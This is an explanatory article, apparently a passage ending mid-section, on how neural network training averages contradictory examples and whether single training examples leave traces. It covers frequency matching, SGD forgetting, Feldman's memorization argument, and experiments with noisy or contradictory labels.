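# How neural network training averages contradictory data, and whether single examples leave traces that can be found

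## What training does, and what a trace of one example could mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time using examples, such as labelled photographs for an image classifier or passages of text for a language model. The finished network consists of the weights and a fixed procedure for computing with them, and does not include the examples themselves. Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text written by people who often contradict each other.

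It is not obvious what a network keeps from contradictory training examples, or whether any single example leaves a trace that someone could later find. Both questions matter in practice because a person may want a private detail removed from a model, and an author may want to show that a company trained a model on her book.

### One sentence on its way through training

Suppose the invented sentence "The Skerra lighthouse opened in 1871" appears on one web page in a language model's training data. The model takes the beginning of a text as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and here the year can count as one token. During training, the correct next token is always available because the text contains it.

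In *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how training turns this into a correction. At each position the procedure computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token actually in the data. If the model gives "1871" a probability of 0.02 after "The Skerra lighthouse opened in", the loss at that position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7, and at 0.99 about 0.01.

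Next comes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The whole list therefore points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. The procedure does not take a step for each sentence on its own. It draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and takes one step for all of them:

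new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here g₁ to g_B are the gradients from the B examples in the batch, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The lighthouse sentence enters as one term in the sum, so its direct contribution to the weights is −η/B times its own gradient. (Adam, a common elaboration of SGD, rescales each weight's step using the recent history of gradients, and then the contributions of separate examples no longer add up so neatly.)

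The size of that contribution depends on what the model has already learned, so the same sentence can move the weights a lot or hardly at all. With cross-entropy loss, the push on the model's score for the correct token is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token. A copy of the sentence pushes about a hundred times harder on the score for "1871" when the model gives that token a probability of 0.02 than when it gives it 0.99.

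If another page gives the year as 1874, its gradient raises the probability of "1874" and lowers that of every other year, including 1871, so the two corrections partly cancel. Under suitable conditions, training eventually leads to frequency matching, where each answer's probability equals its share of the training data.

An epoch is one pass through all the training data. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data with different seeds end with different weights. Pretraining is the long first stage, which trains a language model to predict the next token on a very large, mixed collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller, more specific collection, such as a set of maritime records. A sentence about Skerra can appear in either stage, but in fine-tuning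 far fewer other sentences also change the weights.

### Shared weights

In a database, the lighthouse would have its own row, and someone could look it up, see who entered it, and delete it without changing anything else. A network could in principle work similarly, with one computing unit for each entity. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and grant that it is the easiest scheme to understand, because the physical network mirrors the structure of the knowledge.

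SGD does not reserve such a place. The gradient from the lighthouse sentence has an entry for every weight, and the model also uses those weights for English grammar, other lighthouses and other dates. The next batch changes them again. The small change from the lighthouse sentence also alters the weights at which SGD computes all later gradients, so the later updates differ slightly too. Adding the sentence's gradient back to the finished weights therefore would not, in general, produce the model that would have existed without the sentence.

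Some weights may still matter far more than others for a given sentence, so this does not prove that a trace must be spread evenly. Finding out how it is spread requires examining the network.

### Fifty dogs, then Rover and Fido

Decades before large language models, psychologists disagreed over whether human memory stores abstractions, such as a typical dog, or many particular experiences from which a typical dog can emerge when needed. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, proposed a third possibility, in which the trace of an experience is a change to the strengths of many connections, and the traces of different experiences are superimposed in the same connections.

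Their best-known simulation used a network of only 24 units, each connected to every other. Eight units represented a dog's name and sixteen its appearance, as patterns of +1 and −1. After each presentation, the connection from unit j to unit i changed in proportion to the activation of j times the error at i, which was the difference between the input i received from outside and the input it received from the other units. When the error was zero, the connection didn't change. SGD has the same property because it also corrects errors rather than storing copies of examples.

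McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network on the experience of an imagined boy who sees fifty dogs, each once and each with a different name. Every dog was a random distortion of a single prototype, with a 20% chance of flipping each visual element. The network responded more strongly to the prototype, which it had never received, than to any distortion of it. It learned no link between the prototype and any name. Only the last few dogs left visible irregularities in the weights, because further training had not yet corrected them.

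In a second simulation, the boy regularly meets two dogs, Rover and Fido, and also sees assorted dogs in the park that his father calls "dog". After fifty learning cycles, the name "dog" retrieved the prototype, while "Rover" and "Fido" each retrieved the right individual. The same connections stored the average dog and both individuals, even though Rover's appearance differed from the prototype in only one of the sixteen elements.

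Which of the two outcomes occurs depends in large part on repetition, and one pair of simulations in the paper isolates its effect. McClelland and Rumelhart were reproducing experiments in which people saw letter strings, all of them distortions of a prototype string. In one simulation, the network received five strings three times each. Those strings then scored 0.29 on the paper's measure of how much training had strengthened the response, and the prototype scored 0.24. In the other, the network received fifteen strings, equally far from the prototype, once each. The prototype then scored 0.25, and the same five strings, still among the training items, scored only 0.18. The order reversed even though both simulations used fifteen presentations. Knapp and Anderson (1984) had reported a related pattern with random dots. After seeing few examples, people classified new patterns by their similarity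 to particular old ones, and after seeing many, by their similarity to the prototype.

These are small networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and McClelland and Rumelhart built in part of the fading. In the dog simulations, they let each new weight change decay to a small fixed fraction before presenting the next dog, which plain SGD does not do. The simulations show that averaging and recall of specific items can coexist in shared weights, but they cannot show how often either happens in a model with billions of weights.

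McClelland and Rumelhart also said that convincing evidence that memory stores experiences separately would count against their view. Such evidence might come from an experiment that could separate the effects of different experiences. Retraining an artificial network without Rover comes close to that experiment. But the retrained network would lack Rover's effect even if the original network had superimposed his trace on all the others. An experience can therefore have a separable effect without being stored in a separate location, and the word "trace" can mean either the effect or the location.

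### Four senses of "trace"

A trace, broadly, is any lasting difference in a model caused by one example. Researchers use at least four tests for traces, which do not always give the same result.

A *counterfactual* trace exists if the model would have been different without the example. Taken literally, almost every example passes. Removing the lighthouse sentence changes one batch, then every later step, and so probably nearly every weight in some distant decimal place. A new seed does that too. To be useful, the test has to name a behaviour and average out the accidents of training. The change in that behaviour after retraining without the example is the leave-one-out effect. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a closely related definition, counterfactual memorization, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023:

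mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

The averages cover random subsets of the training data and the randomness of training. If 70% of models trained with the lighthouse sentence complete it correctly, and 65% of models trained without it also do, the score is 0.05. In that case, most of the apparent memory of the sentence comes from something other than training on it.

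A *behavioural* trace exists if the finished model reproduces the example or favours it over comparable text. The clearest case is verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that behavioural tests have a practical advantage because they need only the trained model and the string, while counterfactual tests also need the training data and a second training run.

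Finding a short prompt that elicits a text does not prove that the model memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a published method that searches for such prompts. With Llama 2 13B, the method succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. They therefore propose running the same test on matched text that the model cannot have seen and counting only what exceeds that baseline. This comparison can also reveal memorization that sampling would miss. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, a 50-token continuation could clear the baseline with a probability of around 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, which is far too low for the passage to appear in sampling but too high for ordinary predictability to explain. A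 model's failure to recite a text is therefore weak evidence that no trace of it remains.

An example leaves a *locational* trace if someone can find its effect in particular weights or activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input). Superimposed storage makes such a trace harder to find but does not rule it out.

A trace is *attributable* if some method can work back from the model's behaviour to the example. Retraining once for every candidate example would take far too much computation at scale, so researchers use substitutes such as influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining, as *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains. Whether a trace is attributable depends on the tools as well as the model, because an example may have had a real effect that every current method misses.

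In the Skerra example, suppose that the sentence with 1871 first appeared on a harbour master's blog and that 400 other pages copied it. One further page, a scanned newsletter, gives 1874. The trained model completes the sentence with "1871" every time, so the sentence has left a behavioural trace. Retraining without the blog, over many seeds, changes nothing measurable, because the copies still supply the same sentence. The blog page therefore has no measurable counterfactual trace. An attribution method that scores pages by their text would rate all 401 alike and could not identify the blog as the original source. An engineer might still find a handful of weights that control which year the model gives, but they would not show which page it came from.

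The newsletter is the opposite case. The model never answers "1874", but across many retrainings the average probability it gives "1874" might be 0.3% with the newsletter and 0.1% without it. This difference is a counterfactual trace, but an observer who had only the finished model would probably take the 0.3% for ordinary uncertainty between neighbouring years.

The blog's situation has a real counterpart. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences from the training data that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them. The researchers took a few of these at random, searched the original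 data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of each, passages that differed only slightly. A much stricter filter, which removed any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, reduced the share to about 1%, and more of the remaining completions were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The deleted sequences may still have had an effect. A group of near-duplicates can have a large counterfactual trace even when no single member has one, so whether an example left a trace depends on whether "the example" means one page or everything that closely resembles it. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a recent text, with about half of the tokens replaced at random in one setting. Even a model with half a billion weights then completed the original word for word. The original was not in the fine-tuning data, so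 there was no single source for any attribution method to find.

Theory and experiments with contradictory training data show how far a model averages its examples. Retraining without an example directly tests for a trace in the counterfactual sense. Inserting new text during training tests the counterfactual and behavioural senses together, if the run is compared with one without the insertion. Inspecting weights and activations tests the locational sense, and external tests of a finished model cover the behavioural one. Attribution methods provide evidence about the attributable sense only to the extent that retraining confirms their scores.

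## Theory: how loss minimization treats examples that disagree

The gradients of contradictory examples partly cancel, and the loss function determines the prediction at which they balance. With squared error, the usual loss when a network outputs a number, they balance at the mean of the conflicting answers. With cross-entropy, they balance when the predicted probability of each answer matches how often it appears among the conflicting examples.

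### Means and frequencies

Suppose a network has to output a single number c for an input that occurs n times in the training data, with the answers y₁ to y_n. The squared-error loss is the sum of (y_i − c)². Adding and subtracting the mean answer ȳ inside the bracket splits it in two:

Σ (y_i − c)² = Σ (y_i − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − c)²

The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Training cannot change the first term, which is the spread of the answers. The second term is zero only when c equals ȳ, so the mean is the only value that minimizes the loss.

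Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived the general result that a flexible enough network, trained on unlimited data to minimize squared error, outputs the mean of the answers that occur with each input. He also pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. If 70 pages date the Skerra lighthouse to 1871 and 30 date it to 1874, a network trained this way to predict the year as a number will output 1871.9, which rounds to 1872, a year that appears on none of the pages.

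One of Bishop's test problems was to find the joint angles that bring a robot's hand to a given position. Two different sets of angles can both work while their average puts the hand in the wrong place. His solution was a network that outputs the parameters of several bell curves, so that each answer can have its own peak. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same proof to show that the problem also affects joint-embedding predictive architectures, much newer methods that learn by predicting the internal representation of one part of an input from another part.

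With cross-entropy, the network outputs a probability p_k for each possible answer k. If q_k is the share of training examples that give answer k, the average loss is −Σ q_k ln p_k. The probabilities must sum to one, so *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) finds the minimum with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimizing under a constraint. At the minimum, the ratio q_k/p_k is the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting a little probability towards an answer with a higher ratio would lower the loss. The shares and the probabilities both sum to one, so this ratio is one and p_k = q_k, a result called frequency matching.

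Rewriting the loss also shows how low it can go:

−Σ q_k ln p_k = −Σ q_k ln q_k + Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the answers and depends only on the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative, reaching zero only when they are equal. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022) uses this split to prove, for two possible answers, that the lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the answer given the input. When examples give different answers to the same input, this entropy is above zero, and training cannot reduce the loss below it.

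Squared error blends the lighthouse's two dates into a third. A language model with cross-entropy loss treats "1871" and "1874" as separate tokens, so its optimum gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and gives "1872" zero. If the software always picks the most probable token, though, it answers "1871" every time, and the user cannot see that "1874" had a probability of 0.3.

### Seventy against thirty

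If 70 of 100 identical prompts have the answer A and 30 have the answer B, and the model gives A probability p, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.693 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.765 at p = 0.9 (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). It is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.611.

The network computes a score for A, called a logit, and converts it into the probability p. As with the lighthouse sentence, each A example pulls the logit up with a strength of 1 − p, and each B example pulls it down with a strength of p. At p = 0.7, the 70 A examples each pull up with 0.3 and the 30 B examples each pull down with 0.7, so the total pull is 21 in each direction.

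At this point the gradients sum to zero, but each example's gradient is still well away from zero. An A example has a loss of 0.357 and a B example a loss of 1.204, and more training on the same data would not lower both. SGD never quite settles because it uses random batches. A batch of eight A's and two B's gives a net upward pull of 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.0, and a batch of six A's and four B's gives a net downward pull of 1.0. The probability therefore keeps fluctuating around 0.7, and the fluctuations shrink as the learning rate gets smaller.

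With A coded as 1 and B as 0, the gradient is linear in the label. *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* (2026) shows that averaging the gradients from conflicting labels therefore gives exactly the gradient from the average label. For example, at fixed weights, a full pass over 70 A's and 30 B's has the same gradient as 100 copies of one example labeled "0.7 A". Discarding outlying labels before averaging breaks the equality.

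Each example has a counterfactual trace in this setting. Removing one A moves the optimum from 0.700 to 69/99, or 0.697, and removing one B moves it to 70/99, or 0.707. But removing any other A would have the same effect, so a particular A cannot be identified from the fitted probability. The effect also shrinks as the data grows. With 100,000 examples in the same proportion, removing one changes the optimum by less than a hundred-thousandth, which is almost certainly too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

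### Order and forgetting

The optimum depends only on counts, but training gets there (or part of the way) one step at a time, and recent steps can count for more. The simplest illustration has a single parameter θ and the rule

θ ← θ + η(y − θ)

where y is 1 for an A example and 0 for a B example. This is SGD on half the squared error, and here too the optimum is 0.7. Each step multiplies the old value of θ by 1 − η before adding ηy. An example seen k steps ago therefore keeps a weight of η(1 − η)^k.

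With η = 0.01, the latest example has a weight of 0.01, and the first of 100 has a weight of about 0.0037. The starting value of θ still has a weight of about 0.37 after 100 steps. Starting at 0.5, 70 ones raise θ to 0.753, and 30 zeros then lower it to about 0.557. In the reverse order, the zeros lower θ to 0.370 and the ones then raise it to about 0.688. Random orders average about 0.627. All three results are below 0.7 because the starting value still has too much weight after one pass.

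After many more passes in random order, θ fluctuates around 0.7, typically by about 0.03 at this learning rate. If η is instead 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, θ is always the plain average of the examples so far, so their order has no effect on it. How fast an example fades therefore depends partly on the chosen learning rate.

Something similar happens in the training of language models, most of which uses AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The factor is 1 − ηλ, where λ is a setting called weight decay. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that the weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count most and the averaging extends over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. In practice the learning rate changes during training, and *Straight to Zero* (2025)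 adds that the rate at one moment is then not enough to tell how much an update contributes. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give the weight of update i in a model after T steps as

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1}λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

With a constant learning rate this is the one-parameter formula again, with ηλ in place of η.

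Bergsma and colleagues then measured what finished models had retained by running them over their own training batches, in the original order, and recording the loss on each. The models had 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. Retention was uneven, and the models did about as well on forgotten early batches as on text they had never seen. The last batches were not the best retained either, because the learning rate was close to zero by then and the updates were tiny. In a run that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the best-retained batches came before the cut.

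The coefficients c_i alone overstated how much of the early batches survived. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to what they call minimizer drift. An update lowers the loss on its batch given the weights at that moment. Once the other weights have moved, the same update may no longer help, even if its numerical share of the weights is intact. Their predictions matched the measured curves only after they added a factor for how far training had progressed.

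The one-parameter rule cannot show drift, because θ is the only weight. It could also easily exaggerate forgetting, because every later example updates that same weight. In a network, an example about a lighthouse and an example about tax law may change largely different combinations of weights, so a thousand tax examples may have little effect on what the network learned about the lighthouse. The rule also leaves out batches and the interaction of different inputs. Its most serious simplification is that it has no input, so a single θ has to serve every example and averaging is the only possible outcome.

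### Inputs that the model can tell apart

Both derivations assume that the examples have the same input. When inputs differ, a network that can tell them apart reaches its lowest loss by predicting the mean or frequencies separately for each kind of input.

Suppose half of the 100 prompts look like web pages, with 45 A's and 5 B's, and half look like scanned newsletters, with 25 of each. The total is still 70 A's and 30 B's, but the best probability for A is now 0.9 in the web style and 0.5 in the newsletter style, and the lowest possible loss drops from 0.611 to 0.509. If all the A's came from web pages and all the B's from newsletters, the lowest possible loss would be zero, and averaging would not reduce the loss. A date, a source's name or a spelling habit could serve as the cue just as well as the layout.

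*Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (2026) makes the same point about squared error. A network averages over groups of examples when nothing in the input separates them, and giving it a code for the group lets it fit each one. The paper measures how strongly two examples contradict each other as the difference between their outputs divided by the distance between their inputs. That ratio is how steep a function must be to fit both. Opposite answers require a very steep function if the two prompts differ only by a comma, but probably not if the prompts are in different languages.

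Hardly any two long passages are exactly the same input, since each lighthouse sentence follows different text. If all 100 prompts are unique, the frequency of A given the prompt is always either 1 or 0, and the network reaches the lowest loss by giving each training example's own answer a probability close to 1. Minimizing the same loss that leads to averaging for identical inputs therefore leads to fitting every example separately for distinct ones, if the network has enough capacity and trains for long enough. Bishop's result avoids this by assuming unlimited data, and he notes that with finite data the network's complexity has to be limited. Modern networks often have capacity to spare, and Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training reaches high accuracy even on large datasets with random labels.

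Under averaging, each B example still has a gradient of magnitude 0.7, which the gradients of the A examples cancel. If the network instead fits each example with a probability of 0.99, each gradient has a magnitude of only 0.01, so there is little to cancel. Which outcome a network reaches depends on how easily it can distinguish the examples with the features it already computes and on how long it trains, so the formula for the optimum does not determine it.

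A perfect fit to 100 prompts doesn't determine the answer to the 101st, because many different functions fit the same training examples. People usually worry that a network that has fitted every oddity in its training data will do worse on new inputs.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for some kinds of data the opposite holds, and that a learner which refuses to fit odd examples has a higher error on new ones. He treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, and draws a training set of n examples at random. The argument needs these assumptions:

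- All members of a subpopulation have the same correct label, and for many subpopulations the learner cannot work out the label without seeing an example.
- The learner may know which frequencies occur in the data, but has no advance knowledge of which subpopulation has which frequency.
- A subpopulation's frequency says nothing about its label.
- The learner's prediction on a training example carries over, at least in part, to other members of the same subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling. He proves it for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions and thinks it likely for deep networks.

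Now consider a subpopulation with exactly one example in the training set. If the learner gets that example wrong, coupling means that it will also tend to get the rest of the subpopulation wrong, and the cost in new errors is the subpopulation's frequency α. The learner doesn't know α. It can only average over the possible values, given that the subpopulation turned up once in n draws:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

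The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance of exactly one appearance, and the extra α in the numerator is the cost. Because frequencies and labels are independent, the costs of separate mistakes simply add up. With full coupling,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of unfitted single examples

Subpopulations with two or more examples contribute similar terms, which can only raise the total. With weaker coupling, every term shrinks accordingly.

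The result depends on the size of τ₁. In one of Feldman's illustrations, half of the data comes from n/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n each, and half from n²/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n² each. The first group is rare but worth learning, because a new sample of the same size will contain about one member of each subpopulation. Members of any given subpopulation in the second group will probably never appear again. Only about 27% of the single examples belong to the first group. Ideally the learner would fit only those, but nothing about a single example shows which group it came from, so the learner has to fit them all. Feldman calculates that, with two equally likely labels, a learner that fits only half of the training set has an error more than 13 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

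Feldman's more realistic case uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. In a ten-class problem where the lowest achievable error is about 15%, a learner that doesn't fit these examples well loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. This loss depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves that if none do, because all are either common or extremely rare, then ignoring single examples barely increases error.

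Fitting a single example is the best policy even when its label happens to be wrong, as long as that label was more likely to be right than any other. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, likewise says that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable at training time. In a well-populated subpopulation, though, the other labels outweigh a wrong one, and fitting the wrong one can do harm. This applies to the newsletter that dates the Skerra lighthouse to 1874, since 401 pages give 1871. If only one page in the whole dataset mentions a lighthouse, Feldman's argument favours fitting whatever date the page gives.

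If a learner fits a label that it could not have predicted from the other examples, then by definition that example has a large leave-one-out effect on its own prediction. Feldman uses this effect as his memorization score, which he and Zhang later measured. The theorem is about the best possible learner, averaged over randomly generated problems. It does not show that SGD comes close to that learner, or that networks memorize for this reason. It also concerns memorizing one label per example, which is much less than memorizing a passage of text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the link between memorization and long-tailed data but warns that memorizing many wrong labels may hurt performance.

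Later theory covers more than labels. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) measures how many bits of information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about the distribution that produced them. In the paper's simplest problem, the learner has to distinguish points in one cluster from background noise, and each point is a list of d numbers. With a single example from the cluster, any accurate learner must retain on the order of d bits about it. With n examples, the minimum for all of them together falls to the order of d/n, and simple algorithms come close to that minimum as long as n is at most √d. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the minimum is 10,000 bits for one example and 100 bits in total for a hundred examples.

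Feldman and colleagues connect this to language models by noting that predicting the next token is also classification, over contexts that form clusters, many of which have few examples. This is a reason to expect models to memorize rare text, but not proof that they do. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

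### What a frequency leaves out

Where averaging does take place, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training examples, separately for each kind of context the model can distinguish. Very different histories can produce the same share. Seventy pages with 1871 could come from 70 people who each checked the harbour records, or from one person and 69 copyists. The 30 pages with 1874 might predate a correction, or there might be two lighthouses called Skerra and both dates might be right. If the prompts are identical, the sum of the gradients is the same in all these cases, and the best probability for 1871 is 0.7. Asking a model at that optimum the same question a million times would not reveal which history produced the data.

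A probability of 0.7 does not necessarily reflect disagreement either. In the one-parameter rule, θ also rises from 0.5 to 0.70 after 51 ones in a row.

A model can retain information about sources if the text includes it. "According to the harbour master, the Skerra lighthouse opened in" is a different input from the bare sentence and can have its own frequencies, whereas a copy without the attribution adds only to the general count. A stated reason can affect the prediction of a year only if it comes before the year. If a page gives 1874 and explains in the next sentence that a fire had destroyed an earlier tower, the explanation is not part of the input from which a language model predicts the year. The model may learn to produce the explanation after "1874", but the loss on the year is the same as if the page had given no reason.

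## Experiments that train on contradictory data

The derivations show which predictions have the lowest loss, but not whether real networks learn to make them. Researchers have tested this by training networks on wrong or contradictory answers. The best-known early experiments used image classifiers, and two of them seem at first to disagree.

### Random labels in image classification

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced every label in a standard image dataset with a random one and trained networks on the result. SGD fitted the random labels perfectly, with the same settings as for the real ones. Nothing connected the images to their labels, so the networks could only have fitted each image separately. On new images they did no better than guessing, an error rate of 90% on CIFAR10, which has ten classes.

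When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network do well on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. Classical theory predicts a small gap between training and test error when the class of possible models is simple, and a network that can fit random labels does not come from a simple class. Whether a network memorizes separate examples or learns what they have in common must therefore depend on the data as well as the network's capacity.

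In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that networks can also learn from data in which most labels are wrong. They added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the trained network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. The result held for several patterns of noise, including errors that favoured easily confused classes, but the networks needed considerably more data.

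This is possible because the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, then among 101 examples that look like a 7, about 11 are labeled 7 (the correct one and ten by chance), and about 10 carry each of the other labels. A network that averages over similar images would give 7 a probability of about 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%, making 7 its most probable answer. In a single group of 101 examples, chance variation can easily outweigh a lead of one label. Over a thousand such groups, the lead grows to about 1,000 labels while the chance variation in it grows only to about 140, so more data helps.

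*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for K classes, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones. As the data grow, a network approaches the best possible classifier if its predicted probabilities converge to the true frequencies and the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in the example above 89.1% of the labels (90 of 101) are wrong.

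The findings on random labels and on label noise are compatible because the first describe performance on training images and the second describe performance on new ones. A network can memorize a wrong label for one image with little effect on how it classifies others, provided that the wrong labels of similar images differ from one another. If 60 of every 100 sevens were labelled 1, most of the labels would be wrong in the same way, and more data would only make the wrong answer more certain.

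### One problem, two answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared scattered and consistent errors in language models. The work is a single-author preprint, and its main models are tiny by current standards, with 3.5 million to 86 million weights. Krestnikov trained them from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

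For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the *random* version of the data, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the *coherent* version, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type contain the same mistake. If that mistake is multiplying only the first term in the bracket by 3, the wrong solution to this problem always ends in 2x + 5.

These experiments usually measure pair accuracy, the fraction of problems on which the model finds the correct solution more probable than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this measure favours the correct solution when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which of 12 possible errors goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution is then more probable in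 every comparison, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its data.

The remedy is to list every wrong solution that the error generator could have written for a problem and add up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong solution) over all listed wrong solutions)

Each problem appears once correctly and once wrongly, so a model that matches the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50% on this summed share. The score is the same whether the model has memorized the particular error in the data or spreads the same probability over all possible errors.

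The table gives the results in percent, averaged over four seeds. A frequency-matching model would score 50 in every column except pair accuracy.

| Weights | Random errors: summed share | Random errors: share against only the error in the data | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent error: summed share | Coherent error: solutions of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
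| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

At 86 million weights, the correct solution has 59.0% of the probability against random errors. That is 9 points above frequency matching, compared with 37 points when the advantage is measured by pair accuracy. Against a coherent error, the correct solution has no advantage at any size. Its share is 43.5–48.8%, which may reflect solution length rather than a slight preference for the false rule. The false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable because they multiply fewer probabilities together. Among problems whose solutions have the same length, the share rises to 46.7–49.3%.

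The smaller models' very low shares against random errors do not show a preference for errors either, because small models spread some probability over answers that never occurred in training, and the summed share counts those answers as wrong. In a calibration on related problems with no errors in the data, where the share should be 100%, it was 64.1% for the smallest model and 99.7% for the largest. Krestnikov also built a second dataset in which each problem appeared in only one version, correct or wrong. With this dataset, the share was 50.2% at 3.5 million weights, 57.6% at 12 million and 59.4% at 86 million, so both datasets show an advantage for correct answers only at the largest of the four sizes.

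Matching the frequencies in the training data minimizes the loss in this setting, so the extra 9 points depart from the optimum. They may not all reflect a preference for correct answers, because the summed share leaves out any probability that the model puts on wrong solutions the generator could not have written. For example, a model that gave the correct solution exactly 50%, the listed errors 35% and unlisted errors 15% would score 0.50/0.85, or 58.8%. Krestnikov grants that a nearly perfect score on error-free data does not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions, and proposes saving absolute probabilities when rerunning the later experiments.

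### When the wrong answers scatter

In two further datasets, each correct solution competed with different random errors, two in one dataset and four in the other. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 33.3% with two errors and 20.0% with four. The 86-million-weight models gave it 44.9% and 36.1%, so its advantage over its frequency did not shrink as errors became more common. Among solutions of equal length, the advantage was 7.6 points with two errors and 11.4 with four. Krestnikov doesn't interpret the increase as a growing preference, and the experiment used only two seeds.

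The correct answer can be the most probable single answer even when it makes up a small minority of the data. If a model gives it a 20% probability and divides the other 80% evenly among eight errors, each error gets only 10%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would then often produce the correct answer. When Krestnikov tested the 86-million-weight models with greedy decoding, they solved 52.8% of the test problems if trained with random errors and 35.5% if trained with a coherent error. Random errors divide the probability of a wrong answer among many alternatives, whereas a coherent error concentrates it on one, so the gap doesn't prove that either group preferred correct answers.

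The same effect can make a model better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, on transcripts of chess games, and it could sometimes play better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. The temperature T sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software picks an answer, by replacing each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T).

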